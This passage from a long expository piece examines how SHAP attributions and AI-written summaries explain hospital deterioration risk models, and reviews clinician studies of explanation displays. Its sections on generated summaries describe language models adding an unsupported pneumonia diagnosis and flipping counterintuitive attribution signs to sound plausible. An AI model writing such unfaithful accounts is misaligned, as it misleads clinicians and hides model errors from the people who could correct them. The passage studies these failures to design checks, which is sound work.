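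Lowering cholesterol does prevent heart attacks, but the evidence comes from randomised trials of treatments. A physician who repeated the sentence would probably be right about the direction of the effect but would have no basis for its size. This error is more tempting than the one about oxygen because physicians can't detect it from their clinical knowledge.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists similar claims from published applied papers. One is that raising an input by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows that this can be wrong even as a description of the model. Another is that one input matters more than another for "the underlying phenomenon". Neither claim follows from a standard attribution method without strong extra assumptions about how the data arose.

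### The same mistake in regression tables

Clinicians can still mistake a contributing signal for a cause when a model is readable, and readability may encourage the mistake. Caruana and colleagues warn that readers will be tempted to interpret their models causally because the models are intelligible.

Epidemiologists call a version of this error the Table 2 fallacy. Medical papers often describe their patients in the first table and list regression coefficients in the second. According to *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* (2026), Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland popularised the term in 2013 to criticise authors who interpret every coefficient in that table as the independent effect of its variable.

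For example, a regression might predict the risk of death after bowel surgery from two inputs, a bowel leak and respiratory failure. In this invented case, a leak always causes respiratory failure, which can also have other causes. The risk of death is 1% for patients with neither, 9% for those with respiratory failure alone, and 11% for those with both. The regression therefore assigns 8 percentage points to respiratory failure and 2 to the leak.

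Preventing a leak would also prevent the respiratory failure it causes, so the risk would fall from 11% to 1%. The leak's coefficient shows only the 2 percentage points of that 10-point drop that don't come from respiratory failure, so a surgeon reading the table might wrongly conclude that leaks hardly matter.

Respiratory failure is a mediator, meaning a step between a cause and its outcome, so including it in the regression hides most of the leak's effect. But estimating the effect of respiratory failure requires including the leak, which is a confounder because it causes respiratory failure and also raises the risk of death in other ways. A single regression can't answer both questions, because respiratory failure has to be left out for the first and included for the second. Adjustment can also create an association that doesn't otherwise exist. If two conditions both lead to intensive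 care admission, adjusting for admission can make them appear related.

Epidemiologists who want a causal answer therefore choose one exposure and build the regression around it. In an example from *Reflection on modern methods* (2020), the coefficient for chemotherapy may estimate its total effect on the risk of a blood clot, if the causal assumptions hold. The coefficients for the adjustment variables generally don't estimate total effects, and studying a different exposure generally requires a different model. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* (2025), a primer for stroke researchers, says the coefficients for the adjustment variables are not worth reporting.

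The developers of a deterioration model include whatever variables improve the prediction. They don't choose an exposure to study, so none of the weights is set up to estimate a causal effect. In a linear model, a SHAP bar is a variable's weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average. A bar chart for such a model is in effect a Table 2 for one patient, and clinicians can misread it in the same way, by taking each variable's contribution as a causal effect.

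### What a causal claim requires

A causal claim has to specify an action, an alternative, an outcome and a period of time. "Lower cholesterol" isn't a specific enough action, because a statin and a change of diet may have different effects on the heart even if they lower cholesterol equally.

A causal claim needs a fair comparison. A randomised trial provides one because chance decides who gets the treatment. Without a trial, researchers have to set out what influences both the treatment and the outcome, usually in a causal diagram, and adjust for it. They can check some of the diagram's implications against the data and estimate how much an unmeasured confounder could distort the result. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* (2025) recommends interpreting a result as causal only where the assumptions hold strongly, and describing it as an association where they hold weakly.

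The records also have to include similar patients, some who received the treatment and some who did not. In the oxygen data, every patient with failing lungs received oxygen, so no statistical method can recover the 30% from those records.

Research on atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disturbance, shows why even a plausible predictor needs a trial. *Novel predictors of late recurrence after catheter ablation for atrial fibrillation* (Chiyu Chen, 2026) reviews what predicts the condition's return after ablation, a procedure that destroys small areas of heart tissue. In the DECAAF study, patients with more scarring in the left atrium had more recurrences, so also destroying the scarred areas seemed a sensible treatment. DECAAF II, a randomised trial in patients with persistent atrial fibrillation, found that the extra ablation did not significantly reduce recurrences and led to more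 safety problems.

The same review gives a hypothetical SHAP result in which an extensive low-voltage zone, an electrical sign of scarring, is "the primary driver of risk". A cardiologist could easily conclude that treatment should target the zone, which is similar to the idea that failed in DECAAF II. Chiyu Chen notes that attributions don't demonstrate causality, but the word "driver" suggests a cause. A physician in Hossain and colleagues' study also praised a SHAP plot for highlighting "risk drivers".

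### Four proposed remedies

Some researchers have tried to put causal knowledge into the attribution itself. In the Shapley calculation, v(S) is the average prediction when only the inputs in S are known. *Null importance* (2026) writes the ordinary version with matching and the causal version as follows:

matching: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

causal: v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

E stands for an average and f for the model. The causal version gives a more realistic explanation because setting one input can change others that depend on it. If the model also used oxygen saturation, and someone had specified how far saturation falls when the oxygen stops, the calculation could include the resulting rise in predicted risk.

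But f is still the model's output, not the patient's outcome. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) makes the same point about causal variants of Shapley values in general. In the model that uses only oxygen, the causal and ordinary versions both give oxygen a bar of +6.4 points, although oxygen lowers the true risk by 19 points.

The causal version also depends on a correct causal diagram. *Causal SHAP* (2025) warns that wrong attributions could lead to misguided treatment. It uses software to infer the causal relationships from data, but this inference requires its own assumptions and can go wrong when an important cause, such as the state of the patient's lungs, is missing from the record.

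Causal knowledge can still correct some misleading signs. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives an example in which ordinary Shapley values link high values of one input to a lower probability of diabetes, and argues that such values can't be interpreted without causal context. Similarly, a model may give "has just eaten" a negative bar even though eating doesn't protect against diabetes. Eating raises blood sugar in healthy people too, so a high reading is less alarming after a meal.

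Another remedy is to estimate the effect of a treatment separately and leave the risk model to predict risk. For a patient with characteristics x, the effect is:

effect(x) = P(event | do(treatment), x) − P(event | do(no treatment), x)

For oxygen in a patient with failing lungs, this is 11% − 30% = −19 percentage points. Of the four remedies, only this one addresses what a clinician should do. It also takes the most work, because each treatment needs its own trial or carefully designed study. A hospital might have such estimates for a few decisions, but not for 97 inputs.

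Attributions can help researchers prepare these studies. *ConfoundingSHAP* describes work in which researchers used SHAP to find which variables predicted whether patients with bleeding around the brain received rescue therapy. They then matched treated and untreated patients on those variables. Other researchers apply SHAP to treatment-effect models to see which characteristics are associated with a larger estimated benefit. The results may help identify patients who would benefit from a treatment, but they don't show that changing one of those characteristics would increase the benefit.

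Labelling the signals that staff can modify would be simpler, but it could draw them to the wrong action. One argument Abgrall and colleagues give for explainable models is that a clinician who knows what lies behind a prediction can concentrate on modifiable factors. Staff can't change the invented patient's age, but they can change her oxygen more easily than anything else on the screen, so the label would draw their attention to the one input they should not turn down. A label such as "treatable" is safe only if it refers to a treatment backed by evidence, and in that case the evidence already supports the action and the attribution adds little.

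The easiest precaution is careful wording. "Flagged because of oxygen need" gives a reason for the alert, while "risk driven by oxygen" suggests that oxygen is harming the patient. "Oxygen need" is also better than "oxygen 36%", because it describes the patient's condition, while the percentage looks like a setting to adjust. These are sensible choices, but there appears to be no experiment on whether clinicians who read "flagged because of" are less likely to mistake a signal for a cause. The word "because" may even lead some to make that mistake, since people use it to explain illnesses as readily as alerts.

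### Where non-causal signals still help

Clinicians routinely use non-causal signs. A high temperature doesn't cause pneumonia, but it is a good reason to listen to the chest. The invented patient's rising oxygen need can likewise give the nurse a place to start checking, even though turning the oxygen down would be a mistake. Abgrall and colleagues add that factors without a clear causal link can greatly improve a model's accuracy, and that medicine doesn't fully understand the causes of every disease. Removing all such factors would make the predictions worse and leave clinicians with fewer clues.

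This defence works well for signals that raise the score and point to something in the patient, but less well for signals that lower the score. A negative bar for asthma would direct attention away from patients who need intensive care, and even a clinician who never looked at the bar would see a risk estimate too low to use in deciding whether to withhold that care.

Signals that reflect staff suspicion have a different weakness. If lactate is on the list mainly because a doctor was worried enough to order it, the doctor learns little from seeing it there. An alert would be most useful for a patient nobody has worried about yet, but she will have no lactate result, which may lower her score.

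## Writing the one-line summary in clinical language

Developers can build the one-line summary from the attributions. For the invented patient, these are 2.0 points for oxygen, 1.8 for age, 4.3 for the three inputs that describe her respiratory rate, and 0.9 for everything else. A nurse on the phone to a surgeon can't use these numbers. To turn them into a sentence, developers have to combine related inputs, add facts from the record, decide what to leave out, and choose how the software will generate the wording.

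### From attributions to a sentence

The developer first assigns every input to a clinical concept, such as breathing, circulation or kidney function, and adds up the attributions within each concept. If oxygen and the three respiratory rate inputs all count as breathing, that concept gets 6.3 of the 9 points. Because the attributions are added, the concepts still account for the whole gap between 2% and 11%. Averaging would lose part of that gap, and it would put respiratory rate behind both oxygen and age, because its three inputs average 1.4 points each. Someone with clinical knowledge has to define the groups, because some inputs fit more than one. Lactate could belong to circulation or infection, and the choice may decide which concept comes first.

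Each reason also needs a direction, which is clearer in words than as an arrow. Falling blood pressure can raise the predicted risk, so an upward arrow beside "blood pressure" could refer to the pressure or to the risk. In a list of reasons for an alert, "blood pressure falling" has only one likely reading.

A list of attributions contains neither the normal range nor the time course, so both have to come from the record. When Haas and colleagues showed German cardiovascular staff a SHAP chart, participants recommended adding normal or threshold values and a better view of change over time. One clinician said they did not know what a SHAP value was. A respiratory rate of 26 is easier for a tired reader to interpret next to "usual 12 to 20", the range that scores zero on NEWS.

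The time course is harder to add correctly. The 9 points are the gap between the patient's risk and the ward average, but "up from 18 to 26 in six hours" describes a change in her own breathing. Someone who had been breathing 26 times a minute for three days would get most of the same points, although his breathing had not worsened. The developer can fix this by using the patient's own record from six hours ago as the baseline. If the model gave her a 4% risk then, the 7-point rise might consist of 4.7 points for respiratory rate, 2.1 for oxygen and 0.2 for other inputs. Her age contributes zero points because it hasn't changed, so nobody has to decide whether to leave it out. This baseline doesn't explain why her risk was already twice the ward average six hours ago.

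If the developer keeps the ward average as the baseline, a sentence that omits her age leaves a fifth of the gap unexplained, so it needs a word such as "mainly". That word is accurate here because breathing accounts for 70% of the gap. When a patient's risk comes from many small contributions, the software needs a different sentence, such as "No single finding accounts for most of this score". Otherwise, it would present whichever concept came first as the reason.

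Missing and coded values need their own rules. If nobody has measured the patient's lactate, the summary must not call it normal. In the pneumonia data that Caruana and colleagues used, a heart rate of 0 stood for any normal rate, so software that copied the stored value into the summary would report a normal heart rate as 0.

The software can then write the sentence with a language model or from a template, which is a fixed phrase with gaps for the values. With 12 concepts and two directions of change, a hospital would need about 24 phrases, which a few clinicians could read and approve in an afternoon. Any mistake in a phrase would recur every time it was used, but someone could find it before the first alert. A language model can handle unusual combinations and write more naturally, but natural wording matters little in a 20-word line, and the software has to check every new sentence.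 A sensible compromise is to have a language model draft the phrases once, for clinicians to correct and approve.

### Two sentences for the invented patient

A template could produce this sentence:

"Flagged mainly for breathing: rate up from 18 to 26 a minute in six hours (usual 12 to 20), now on 4 litres of oxygen."

A language model with the same attributions and the knowledge that she has just had surgery might write this one:

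"Pneumonia after surgery is driving her breathing rate up to 26 and her oxygen need to 4 litres."

The second sentence reads better, sounds more like a doctor, and has the correct numbers. But the deterioration model has no output for pneumonia, and nothing in her record confirms that she has it.

| Phrase | Support in the record | Support in the attributions |
|---|---|---|
| "rate up from 18 to 26 a minute in six hours" | Two charted values with their times | 4.3 points |
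| "now on 4 litres of oxygen" | Current oxygen entry | 2.0 points |
| "mainly for breathing" | Not needed | 6.3 of 9 points |
| "pneumonia" | **None** | **None** |
| "is driving" | **None** | **None**, because attributions don't show causes |

The added diagnosis would be right only by luck, and it could do harm because it is believable. Chest infections are common after bowel surgery, and the practitioners in Morgan and colleagues' survey already overestimated the probability of pneumonia in a patient with a cough and fever. A junior doctor who read the second sentence might order a chest X-ray and antibiotics and examine her abdomen less carefully. If her bowel is leaking, that would delay her treatment by hours.

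### Checking a generated sentence

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) automates part of this comparison. One language model wrote an explanation of up to ten sentences from a SHAP table, covering the four inputs with the largest attributions. In a second step, a language model extracted each input's rank, sign (whether it raised or lowered the prediction) and value from the text. A simple rule then compared these with the table and reported any mismatch, and the model that wrote the explanation revised it.

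In one example from He and Martens, a fluent generated explanation of a student's school results gave the student's score for going out with friends as 5 instead of 4, reversed the effect of weekend drinking, and swapped the ranks of going out and past failures. They tested several versions of the process with five language models on five datasets. In the best combination, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, three rounds of revision reduced the number of unfaithful explanations by 90%.

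The invented patient's pneumonia sentence would probably pass this test. Its values are correct, both signals raise her predicted risk, and an evaluator checking the rank, sign and value of known inputs has nowhere to record a diagnosis. He and Martens count any mention of an input missing from the table as a faithfulness error, which covers the diagnosis, but the three comparisons might not detect it.

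A check for ward summaries therefore needs stricter rules. Every value must match an entry in the record, including its time and type, so that the software can't present the highest respiratory rate of the past 24 hours as the current one. Every reason must match a concept with a large enough attribution and the right sign. The check should block any sentence that contains a clinical term outside the approved list, such as "pneumonia", "sepsis" or "respiratory failure". It should also block causal wording such as "driving", "due to" or "leads to", unless separate evidence supports it. When a sentence fails, the software can use the template instead. Together, these rules leave a language model little choice of wording, which is another reason to prefer a template for a single line.

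A sentence can pass every check and still misdescribe the model. *How good is my story?* (2024) evaluates explanations that language models write from SHAP tables. It measures how faithful they are to the table, and treats this as faithfulness to the model only by assuming that the table is fully faithful. As the simple ward model showed, a table made by matching patients can give half the credit to an oxygen input that the model never uses. A sentence that faithfully copied this table would name oxygen as a reason.

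These checks also don't detect tone. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) points out that two texts can be equally faithful and complete while one sounds encouraging and the other discouraging. "Only 4 litres of oxygen" and "already on 4 litres of oxygen" contain the same value, but a nurse with five other patients may respond to them differently.

### What happened when clinicians got text as well as bars

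Hur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour*, tested clinical text on 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. In this vignette study, participants made a decision on each case, saw a system's advice, and decided again. They saw six cases with each of three displays, in a counterbalanced design to even out order effects. The first display showed only the result, the second added a SHAP chart, and the third showed the result, the chart and a clinical interpretation.

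The study measured acceptance by the weight of advice, which conventionally means the share of the distance between a person's first answer and the advice that the person then moves:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a surgeon plans to order 2 units of blood, the system recommends 6, and the surgeon then orders 5, the weight is (5 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.75. A weight of 0 means the advice did not change the order, and 1 means the surgeon followed it completely.

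Acceptance was highest with the clinical interpretation. The supplementary results break it down by seniority and department.

| Group | Result only | Result and SHAP | Result, SHAP and clinical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Medical departments | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Surgical departments | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
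| Emergency departments | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

The differences among the three displays were significant for residents, faculty, medical departments and emergency departments, but not for fellows or surgical departments. The surgical result is notable because the task was about surgery, although a real difference can easily go undetected in small subgroups. The text also made the system seem easier to use. The system's average score on a standard 100-point usability scale rose from 60.3 with the result only to 68.5 with SHAP and 72.7 with both SHAP and the text, and participants did not find the fuller display more complex.

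This is the most direct evidence that clinicians respond to clinical wording, but it doesn't show that a sentence can replace a bar chart. Everyone who read the text also had the SHAP chart, so the study can't separate the benefit of the text from the benefit of having both. The text also gave participants more to read and more reasons to agree, and these may have persuaded them rather than its clinical language.

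Weight of advice measures how far clinicians move toward the advice, so a persuasive sentence attached to wrong advice would score well. If the surgeon's patient needed only 2 units, moving from 2 to 5 would waste three units of blood, and the weight of advice would still be 0.75. A hospital could conclude from the study that clinical text makes staff more willing to follow a system, but that is a benefit only if the system's advice is accurate.

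*CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) went further in replacing the usual bars. The system reads the transcript of a structured interview and predicts whether a young person is at high risk of psychosis. An ordinary SHAP chart would list single words, which mean little out of context. Fong, Wang and colleagues therefore divided each interview into 15 groups of symptoms, such as suspiciousness or ideas of guilt, and worked with clinicians on new displays. They averaged the SHAP values within each group to produce a bar chart of symptoms. They also picked out the sentence with the highest average contribution, and had a language model write up to three sentences about the symptom, with a quotation from the interviewee.

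Twenty-eight psychiatrists, psychologists and trained research assistants rated how interpretable each display was on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Display | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of words | 2.18 |
| Transcript with highlighted words | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptoms | 3.71 |
| One generated narrative | 4.08 |
| Several generated narratives | 4.21 |
| One selected sentence | 4.25 |
| Bar chart of symptoms with a narrative | 4.32 |

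Grouping the words into symptoms raised the rating by about 1.5 points, even without a narrative. The combined display was rated highest, but not significantly higher than the other three text displays. A single selected sentence did about as well as a newly written paragraph, and several participants asked for shorter text, including one who wanted "dot points" instead of a paragraph. For a ward screen, this supports putting effort into the symptom groups and keeping the text short.

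These were ratings of preference, and nobody used the displays to make a clinical decision. The questionnaire may also have encouraged generous ratings, because it came from the developers, described the system as very exciting and quoted its accuracy of over 90%.

Fong and colleagues also ran an automatic consistency check on the generated narratives, which classed 6.76% of statements as contradicted. At that rate, a hospital with 410 alerts a day and one statement per alert would show staff about 28 contradicted statements a day. The systems and texts are too different for this to be a forecast, but it shows how a modest error rate adds up. A check for contradictions can also miss invented additions, such as a mention of pneumonia when the source neither confirms nor rules it out.

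The prompt that produced the narratives contained an interview excerpt and the name of a symptom, but no attributions. SHAP determined which part of the interview to show, and the language model then described what the person had said. The narrative therefore summarizes the person's words but doesn't explain how the classifier responded to them, although a clinician who sees it under the prediction could easily assume that it does.

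### Fluent text and correct decisions

Two larger experiments measured accuracy instead of preference. Both concerned diagnosis from images and used text generated by versions of GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, reports in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that *Nature Medicine* published the work under a new title in August 2026. Each participant judged 12 images. An image model suggested a diagnosis with a confidence level, and the researchers randomly assigned participants to see this output alone or with a heat map of the important areas, a set of similar images, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that can read images.

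The lay people had to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from a harmless mole, and the image model was right for 10 of their 12 images. Written explanations made them more likely to follow the model, whether it was right or wrong.

| Change in lay people's accuracy | Prediction and confidence only | With written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All images | +4.8 points | +7.7 points |
| Image model right | +8.6 points | +13.4 points |
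| Image model wrong | −14.6 points | −21.1 points |

The types of explanation did not differ significantly overall, but the larger loss from wrong predictions was significant. Compared with the prediction alone, the text added 4.8 points when the model was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. By these figures, text helps on average only if the model is right more than about 58% of the time. That threshold depends on the task, and a risk estimate isn't simply right or wrong. But 86 of every 100 high-risk eCART scores are not followed by deterioration, so text that made staff respond more strongly to every alert would also add to the many needless responses.

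The physicians had the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each image without the patient's history. Unaided, they put the correct diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time. The image model's prediction and confidence raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and the version with written explanations raised it by 17.7. Zewe's MIT news article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. Their average was highest in that condition, but the 8.1-point difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse with the text to 4.4 points better, so the experiment gives no sign that the text helped physicians and can't establish that it hurt them.

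Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to expertise. Their comparison with 320 medical students, who relied on the model more, supports this. Another possible explanation is that the physicians were rarely right without help, so they had little accuracy to lose. One advantage of the written explanations was that physicians who received them were more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without the AI.

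The timing of the AI's output also mattered. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they were right only when the image model was right. Among physicians with written explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's output before making their own first diagnosis than when they saw it afterward.

The texts show how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. The image model made the prediction, and GPT-4V wrote reasons for it afterwards. In one case, the image model mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation said that the mole's two halves didn't match, which is a standard warning sign of melanoma. Xu and colleagues found that such texts rarely invented a sign and more often applied real criteria to features that were only partly present or hard to see. A checker who compared each phrase with the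 picture might accept most of them.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had a more favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups, and each group diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and scans. One group worked alone. The other three saw GPT-4's output in different forms. One saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, one saw a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and one saw a step-by-step account leading to one diagnosis.

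Radiologists with the step-by-step account were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis with little explanation. Radiologists with the list of five were not significantly more accurate than those who worked alone. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists with the list followed the diagnosis in 80% of cases, compared with about 30% in each of the other two groups with advice.

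Part of the benefit may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when asked to reason step by step, against 75% with the standard output. Spitzer and colleagues found that the step-by-step explanation kept its advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. It had no significant effect when they used only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, but they note that this restriction removed the cases where advice could make the most difference. It is therefore unclear how much the explanation itself contributed.

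The step-by-step accounts averaged 189 words, about eight times the length of the invented patient's summary. A radiologist can compare each step with the scan on the screen, but a ward nurse reading one line on a phone has less to compare and less time. The result is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a short summary. Neither experiment tested text written from attributions.

### When the faithful reason sounds wrong

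Clinicians prefer explanations that match what they expect, as the Australian and German interviews showed. But a faithful explanation sometimes can't match, because the model has learned something strange. In the pneumonia model, asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. A faithful summary for a patient with asthma would be "Predicted risk is low, partly because she has asthma". Most doctors would find this absurd, and their reaction might lead someone to find and correct the error.

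A language model might hide the problem. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* warns that language models may flip the sign of attributions that seem counterintuitive, or alter values to fit expectations. In this case, the summary might become "Predicted risk is low despite her asthma". That sentence agrees with medical knowledge, but the risk model actually counted asthma as lowering her risk. The doctor would have no reason to object, and the risk estimate would still be too low.

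Testing displays by preference makes this more likely. If a hospital asks clinicians to choose among several generated summaries, they will tend to pick the more plausible ones, whether or not those are faithful. Developers who train models or explanations to agree with medical knowledge face a related problem. Measuring plausibility automatically is also hard. He and Martens describe an earlier attempt that used perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, but it did not work when the researchers embedded the assumptions they wanted to test in full paragraphs.

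The one-line summary can reasonably leave out a reason that is faithful to the model but looks odd to a clinician. A nurse has a few seconds to read the line and can't repair the model, and an odd reason could distract her from a patient who needs help. This doesn't justify changing the reason to make it plausible. The software can omit asthma from the line, keep its true sign in the full list of attributions, and report the conflict to the people who maintain the model. If the odd signal is also the largest one, omitting it would make the rest of the line misleading, so the summary should state that the main reason for the score needs review.

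### Summarising the patient's changes

The hospital can avoid much of this difficulty by no longer presenting the line as an explanation of the model. For the invented patient, the screen could show her risk and, under the heading "Changes in the past six hours", the following line:

"Respiratory rate 18 to 26 (usual 12 to 20). Now on 4 litres of oxygen."

The wording is almost the same as in the faithful summary, but the meaning is different. This version is true if the record is accurate. It doesn't depend on the baseline, how the software filled in missing inputs, or which attribution method the developer chose, and it remains true if the hospital retrains the model. It also answers the clinicians' question about what has changed.

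The developer can select the changes by a clinical rule, for example by listing the vital signs whose NEWS points have risen most. That rule would list both her respiratory rate and her oxygen. The developer can also use the attributions to choose which parts of the record to show, as in CHiRPE, while keeping the wording only about the patient. A clinical rule is easier to explain, but one based on NEWS would miss a change in blood results, which the model uses and NEWS leaves out.

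With this approach, the line could leave out the main reason for the alert, for instance if most of her extra risk came from her blood tests. The heading may not prevent the misunderstanding, because people tend to read a sentence next to an alert as the reason for it. The line also gives staff no chance to notice that the model relies on something absurd, such as a protective effect of asthma.

The software can reduce the first problem by comparing the line with the attributions before showing it. If the changes listed in the line account for most of the rise in predicted risk, the software can show it unchanged. If they account for only a small part, it can add "Most of the rise in this score comes from other results" and a link to those results. An error in the attributions would then produce an unnecessary or missing warning instead of a false statement about the patient. None of these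 experiments compared such a line with one that claims to explain the score. That comparison would need cases where the patient's most visible change is not what raised the score, because the two kinds of summary differ most in those cases.

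## Whether attributions improve clinicians' decisions

A hospital that puts a bar chart next to the invented patient's 11% wants staff to make better decisions than they would with the number alone. Researchers have often tested whether clinicians like such charts, but less often whether the charts improve decisions. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) analysed 82 user studies from a search in May 2024. Of these, 58 used explanations based on feature importance, the category that includes attributions, and SHAP was the most common method. The average study had about 35 participants, and half of the purely quantitative ones had 16 or fewer. According to the review, most evaluations of explanations focus on understanding, trust and performance, which are very different goals.

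### Four outcomes that studies can measure

The table separates four outcomes and applies each to the invented patient's ward.

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | What success would look like on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Rankings, ratings and comments | Nurses like the bar chart |
| Self-reported trust or understanding | Agreement with statements such as "this increased my trust in the prediction" | Nurses say that they trust the 11% more |
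| Decision accuracy | Decisions compared with a known right answer | Nurses call the surgeon for the patients who need it, and seldom for the others |
| Patient outcome | Deaths, transfers and complications | Fewer patients die of a leaking bowel |

An explanation can improve one of these without improving the next. A nurse can like a chart but misread it, or trust a prediction more even though it is wrong for her hospital. She can also make the right decision but have to wait three hours for a surgeon who is operating.

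Many experiments, such as Hur and colleagues' study of blood orders, measure how far a decision moves toward the advice rather than whether the decision improves. Researchers can't call a larger shift an improvement unless they know the right answer. *Clinical XAI*, Mesinovic and Zhu's tutorial covering 97 studies, also classifies expert review separately from impact on decisions.

Patient outcomes are the hardest to study. Gallo and colleagues found that even Stanford's whole alert procedure had a barely significant effect on escalations. If adding a bar chart had a quarter of that effect, a trial would need about 16 times as many patients to detect it equally well, because halving an effect quadruples the number of patients needed.

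### Comparing explanations with the prediction alone

An experiment that compares unaided clinicians with clinicians who see a prediction and an explanation can't show whether the prediction or the explanation helped. It also needs a group, or a stage, in which clinicians see only the prediction.

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) included that stage in a study of ultrasound images. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated the age of a fetus from an image of its head. They judged 65 images unaided, then judged them again at least a day later with a model's estimate, and after at least another day with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation used heat maps to match parts of the image with parts of training images, unlike a bar chart of named inputs.

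The average error fell from 23.5 days unaided to 15.7 days with the model's estimate, and then to 14.3 days with the explanation, though the second drop was not statistically significant. Of the 9.2 days of improvement, 7.8 came with the estimate alone, so a study that skipped that stage could have credited all 9.2 to "explainable AI". The remaining 1.4 days may not be due to the explanation either, because participants always saw it last, when they were judging the images for the third time.

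The effect also varied widely between participants. Six became more accurate when they saw the explanations, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. Treating these ten published changes as a sample gives a 95% confidence interval for the average change from about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. The study therefore doesn't establish a benefit or rule out a useful one. Nothing the researchers knew about the participants beforehand, including their age and experience, predicted who would improve.

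One of the participants who got worse wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", and stopped looking at its predictions. The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so this participant was ignoring good predictions. An explanation that puts someone off can take away the benefit of a good model. Participants' confidence rose slightly at the last stage, although their accuracy had not improved significantly and their stated trust in the model had, if anything, fallen.

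Sonographers normally date a pregnancy by measuring the fetus, so judging its age by eye was unfamiliar to them. They had more reason to defer to a model than a ward nurse has when judging a patient's breathing. The size of each step may therefore differ on a ward, but the middle stage is still needed.

### What clinicians thought of three explanations for deterioration

The study closest to the invented patient's case measured clinicians' preferences and self-reports. Brown and colleagues, whose counterfactual display could make a lower oxygen flow look like a target, recruited 39 nurses and physicians from critical care and hospital medicine at two American academic centres. Another 23 people started the survey but did not finish it. The model used 55 inputs to predict the same event as the invented patient's model.

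The researchers built five synthetic cases from the records of patients whose predicted risk was in the top 5%, altering some values to raise the risk further. A clinician on the research team checked that the cases were realistic. For each case, participants learned that the model had flagged the patient and read a table showing 13 inputs over time. They then ranked the five inputs they thought best indicated high risk.

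Participants next saw three explanations of the prediction, one at a time and in random order:

- The attribution chart used integrated gradients, with the median of 100 training patients as its baseline. Its bars were in standard deviations, so a score of 4.5 for oxygen meant that this value raised the predicted risk far more than most others did, not that it added 4.5 percentage points.
- The counterfactual showed replacement values for a few inputs, as in the oxygen example.
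- The rule listed conditions that were enough to keep the prediction in the top 5%, almost regardless of the other inputs. One rule required lactate above 1.4, oxygen above 21%, a respiratory rate above 20 and a heart rate above 92, each at a stated time.

After each explanation, participants could change their ranking. They also rated three statements on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement).

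| Average over the five cases | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Number of inputs re-ranked | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attributions came first in every row, and their advantage over each alternative was significant after adjustment for the case, the order and the participant's background. But the differences were small, with those in the ratings about a fifth of a step on a five-step scale. When participants rated each type of explanation again at the end of the survey, attributions no longer had a significant lead in trust or in either kind of understanding.

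The participants' views on length were much clearer. Thirty of the 39 wanted to see only the top few inputs with their importance, not the full list, and 32 of 38 preferred a short rule to a complete one. Eighteen wanted several types of explanation together; 15 of them included attributions, and 15 included counterfactuals. Physicians considered explanations more important after using them than before, while nurses' opinions did not change. Brown and colleagues suggest that nurses follow protocols more closely, so an explanation is less likely to affect what they do.

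The rankings are the study's only measure of behaviour. On average, participants re-ranked fewer than one input after each explanation. Brown and colleagues conclude that explanations can improve decisions by highlighting important inputs, but the study had no correct ranking against which to judge the changes. A physician who moves lactate up her ranking after seeing its long bar may have noticed a warning sign she had missed, or she may have mistaken lactate's weight in the model's calculation for a fact about the patient.

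The attribution charts also showed an average of 5.6 inputs, compared with 3.8 inputs in the counterfactuals and 3.8 conditions in the rules. The additional inputs gave participants more opportunities to change a list of five, and a chart of ranked inputs resembles the ranking task.

Every patient in the study had a high predicted risk, and participants knew it, so the experiment can't show whether any explanation helps a clinician distinguish a patient who needs a visit from one who doesn't. No group rated its trust in the same predictions without an explanation, either. The results can therefore help a hospital choose the form and length of an explanation, but not decide whether to show one.

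### Risk scores in cancer referral

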